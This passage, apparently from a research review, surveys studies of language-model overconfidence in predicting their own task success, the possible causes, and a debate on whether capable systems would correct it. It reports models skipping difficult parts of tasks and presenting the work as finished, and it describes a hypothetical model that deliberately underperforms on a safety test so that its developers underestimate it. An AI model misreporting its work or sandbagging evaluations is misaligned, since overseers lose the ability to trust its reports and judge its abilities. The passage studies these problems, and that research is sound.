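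GLM-5.2's smaller error suggests that overconfidence shrinks as models improve, but Barkan and colleagues found that trend in only one of three model families. They asked Claude, GPT and Llama models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All of them overestimated it, though each more capable Claude model did so by less. Most of the models they tested are now more than a year old, so the results can't settle how well the newest ones judge themselves. Newer models could still overestimate their work, because it falls short on real tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

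### Why these results don't identify a cause

None of these tests varied the rewards a model received in training, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or noise. A commercial model learns from human text, examples of good answers and several kinds of reward, and any of these could have made it overconfident. Small open models were already very overconfident before RLVR, so at least some of the error probably comes from earlier training.

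Two comparisons come closer to testing the effect of training, but neither clearly shows that training is the cause. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. On TBLite, its success rate was 13 points higher than the original's, and its average forecast was about 3 points lower. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on longer tasks, reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning, were no better calibrated than other models and sometimes worse. But the models also differed in size, age and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

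The overconfidence could plausibly come from human text instead of reinforcement learning. People who publish a patch usually call it a fix without estimating the chance that it works. A model that imitates them would sound confident whatever rewards it later received. Gemini's average forecast of 99 percent may also reflect the numbers it habitually writes more than any estimate of its ability, much like the bunched confidence levels that Wang and colleagues found.

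The choice of tasks could also create overconfidence. Researchers prefer benchmarks that current models often fail, because easy ones no longer distinguish between models. A model that has correctly learned that it solves 70 percent of ordinary programming requests will look badly overconfident if it predicts the same rate on a benchmark of unusually hard ones. The automated tests may also check for details that the task description omits, which no forecaster could foresee. Before starting work, all three of Kaddour and colleagues' models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared forecasts were correct. The models came from three companies, so their agreement suggests that they all misjudged something about the tasks, although similar training could also explain it.

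Reinforcement learning could cause overconfidence even without noise if the grader rewards work for looking successful. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that skip difficult parts of a task and then present the work as finished. These observations come mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long tasks that are hard to check. The author suspects that graders rewarded models for leaving out the parts where a failure would show and for not mentioning the omission. Such a reward would be biased, like the boat-racing agent's score, rather than noisy.

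The same account raises doubts about whether the models believe their own reports. When the author asked directly whether a model had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't. Such a model may judge its work accurately but exaggerate when describing it. That kind of exaggeration can't explain the forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, because the researchers asked for them directly. But recognizing a skipped step is easier than predicting whether a finished patch will pass its tests.

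### Whether more capable systems would correct the error

AI safety researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much this overconfidence matters for later systems. Some worry that the first AI systems able to do advanced research will be too sure of their results. If such a system designed a more powerful successor and wrongly believed its safety measures would work, the outcome could be disastrous even though the system meant no harm. Examining its internal activity might not reveal the problem, because the system would believe what it said.

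Sceptics reply that a system capable of such research must be able to learn from its mistakes. General overconfidence produces the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so the system would lower its estimates after a few failures. They also argue that an overconfident system would make slow progress because it would keep pursuing plans that didn't work, and that one with harmful aims might fail early enough to give people a warning.

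People who worry about this problem reply that a system can be very capable without being good at everything. It can correct its estimates only if it finds out how accurate its earlier ones were, which may be difficult or impossible. They also doubt that companies will reliably fix a flaw just because the fix looks easy.

The evidence supports one of the sceptics' points, that a model's estimates of its own success are easy to correct for anyone who has the results. Correcting GPT's estimates statistically required only a record of its forecasts and the outcomes. Training can have a similar effect. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that carried out household tasks in a text-based game. At every step the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and training rewarded accurate estimates using the Brier score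 or a variant of it. The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed tasks as well as before.

Models are less reliable at making this correction for themselves. In the contract experiment, every model had evidence of its own failures and remained overconfident, although several improved. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a partial exception that supports the sceptics, because it changed its decisions much more than its estimates, which counts as learning if the concern is reckless action. GPT-4.1 had the same opportunity and barely changed, so the ability to write good code evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice its own failures. These models could learn only from what was in the conversation, and a system that kept learning over months might do better.

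The statistical correction would make GPT's estimates right on average, but their AUROC would still be 0.58, because the correction doesn't change their order. The estimates would reflect that GPT fails about two-thirds of such tasks, but they would do little to identify which ones. Hathidara found a similar limit after training. The agent learned from its first step to recognise many of the tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from an unsuccessful one at the same task.

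A corrected average might still prevent some disasters. Suppose a failure would do nine times as much harm as a success would do good, so that an agent should act only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. An agent that gives itself a 99 percent chance would go ahead, and one that knows it succeeds 22 percent of the time would not. But it is hard to decide which past results to count. A system that had never designed a successor would have no record at that task, though its record on ordinary programming might be excellent.

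Overconfidence also limits what a harmful system can do, as the sceptics say. Barkan and colleagues describe a model that deliberately scores below its ability on a safety test so that its developers underestimate it. If it aims for 50 percent by trying its best on half the questions and failing the rest, but gets only 70 percent of the first half right, it will score about 35 percent, an odd result that evaluators might notice. Better self-knowledge would make the deception more precise, so fixing overconfidence has a drawback if the system has bad aims.

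The main disagreement concerns tasks with little or no feedback, and the experiments on updating provide almost no evidence about those. Programming tests and text-based games give a clear result within minutes, and what a model learns from such results may carry over only partly to other tasks, as it did in Damani and colleagues' confidence training. The Redwood Research post gives about a 70 percent chance that, within a year, the misbehaviour it describes will overall be much rarer or at least no longer a main obstacle to using the models. It is less confident that models will stop overselling their work, and considers it very likely that similar problems will persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about whether the work is good.
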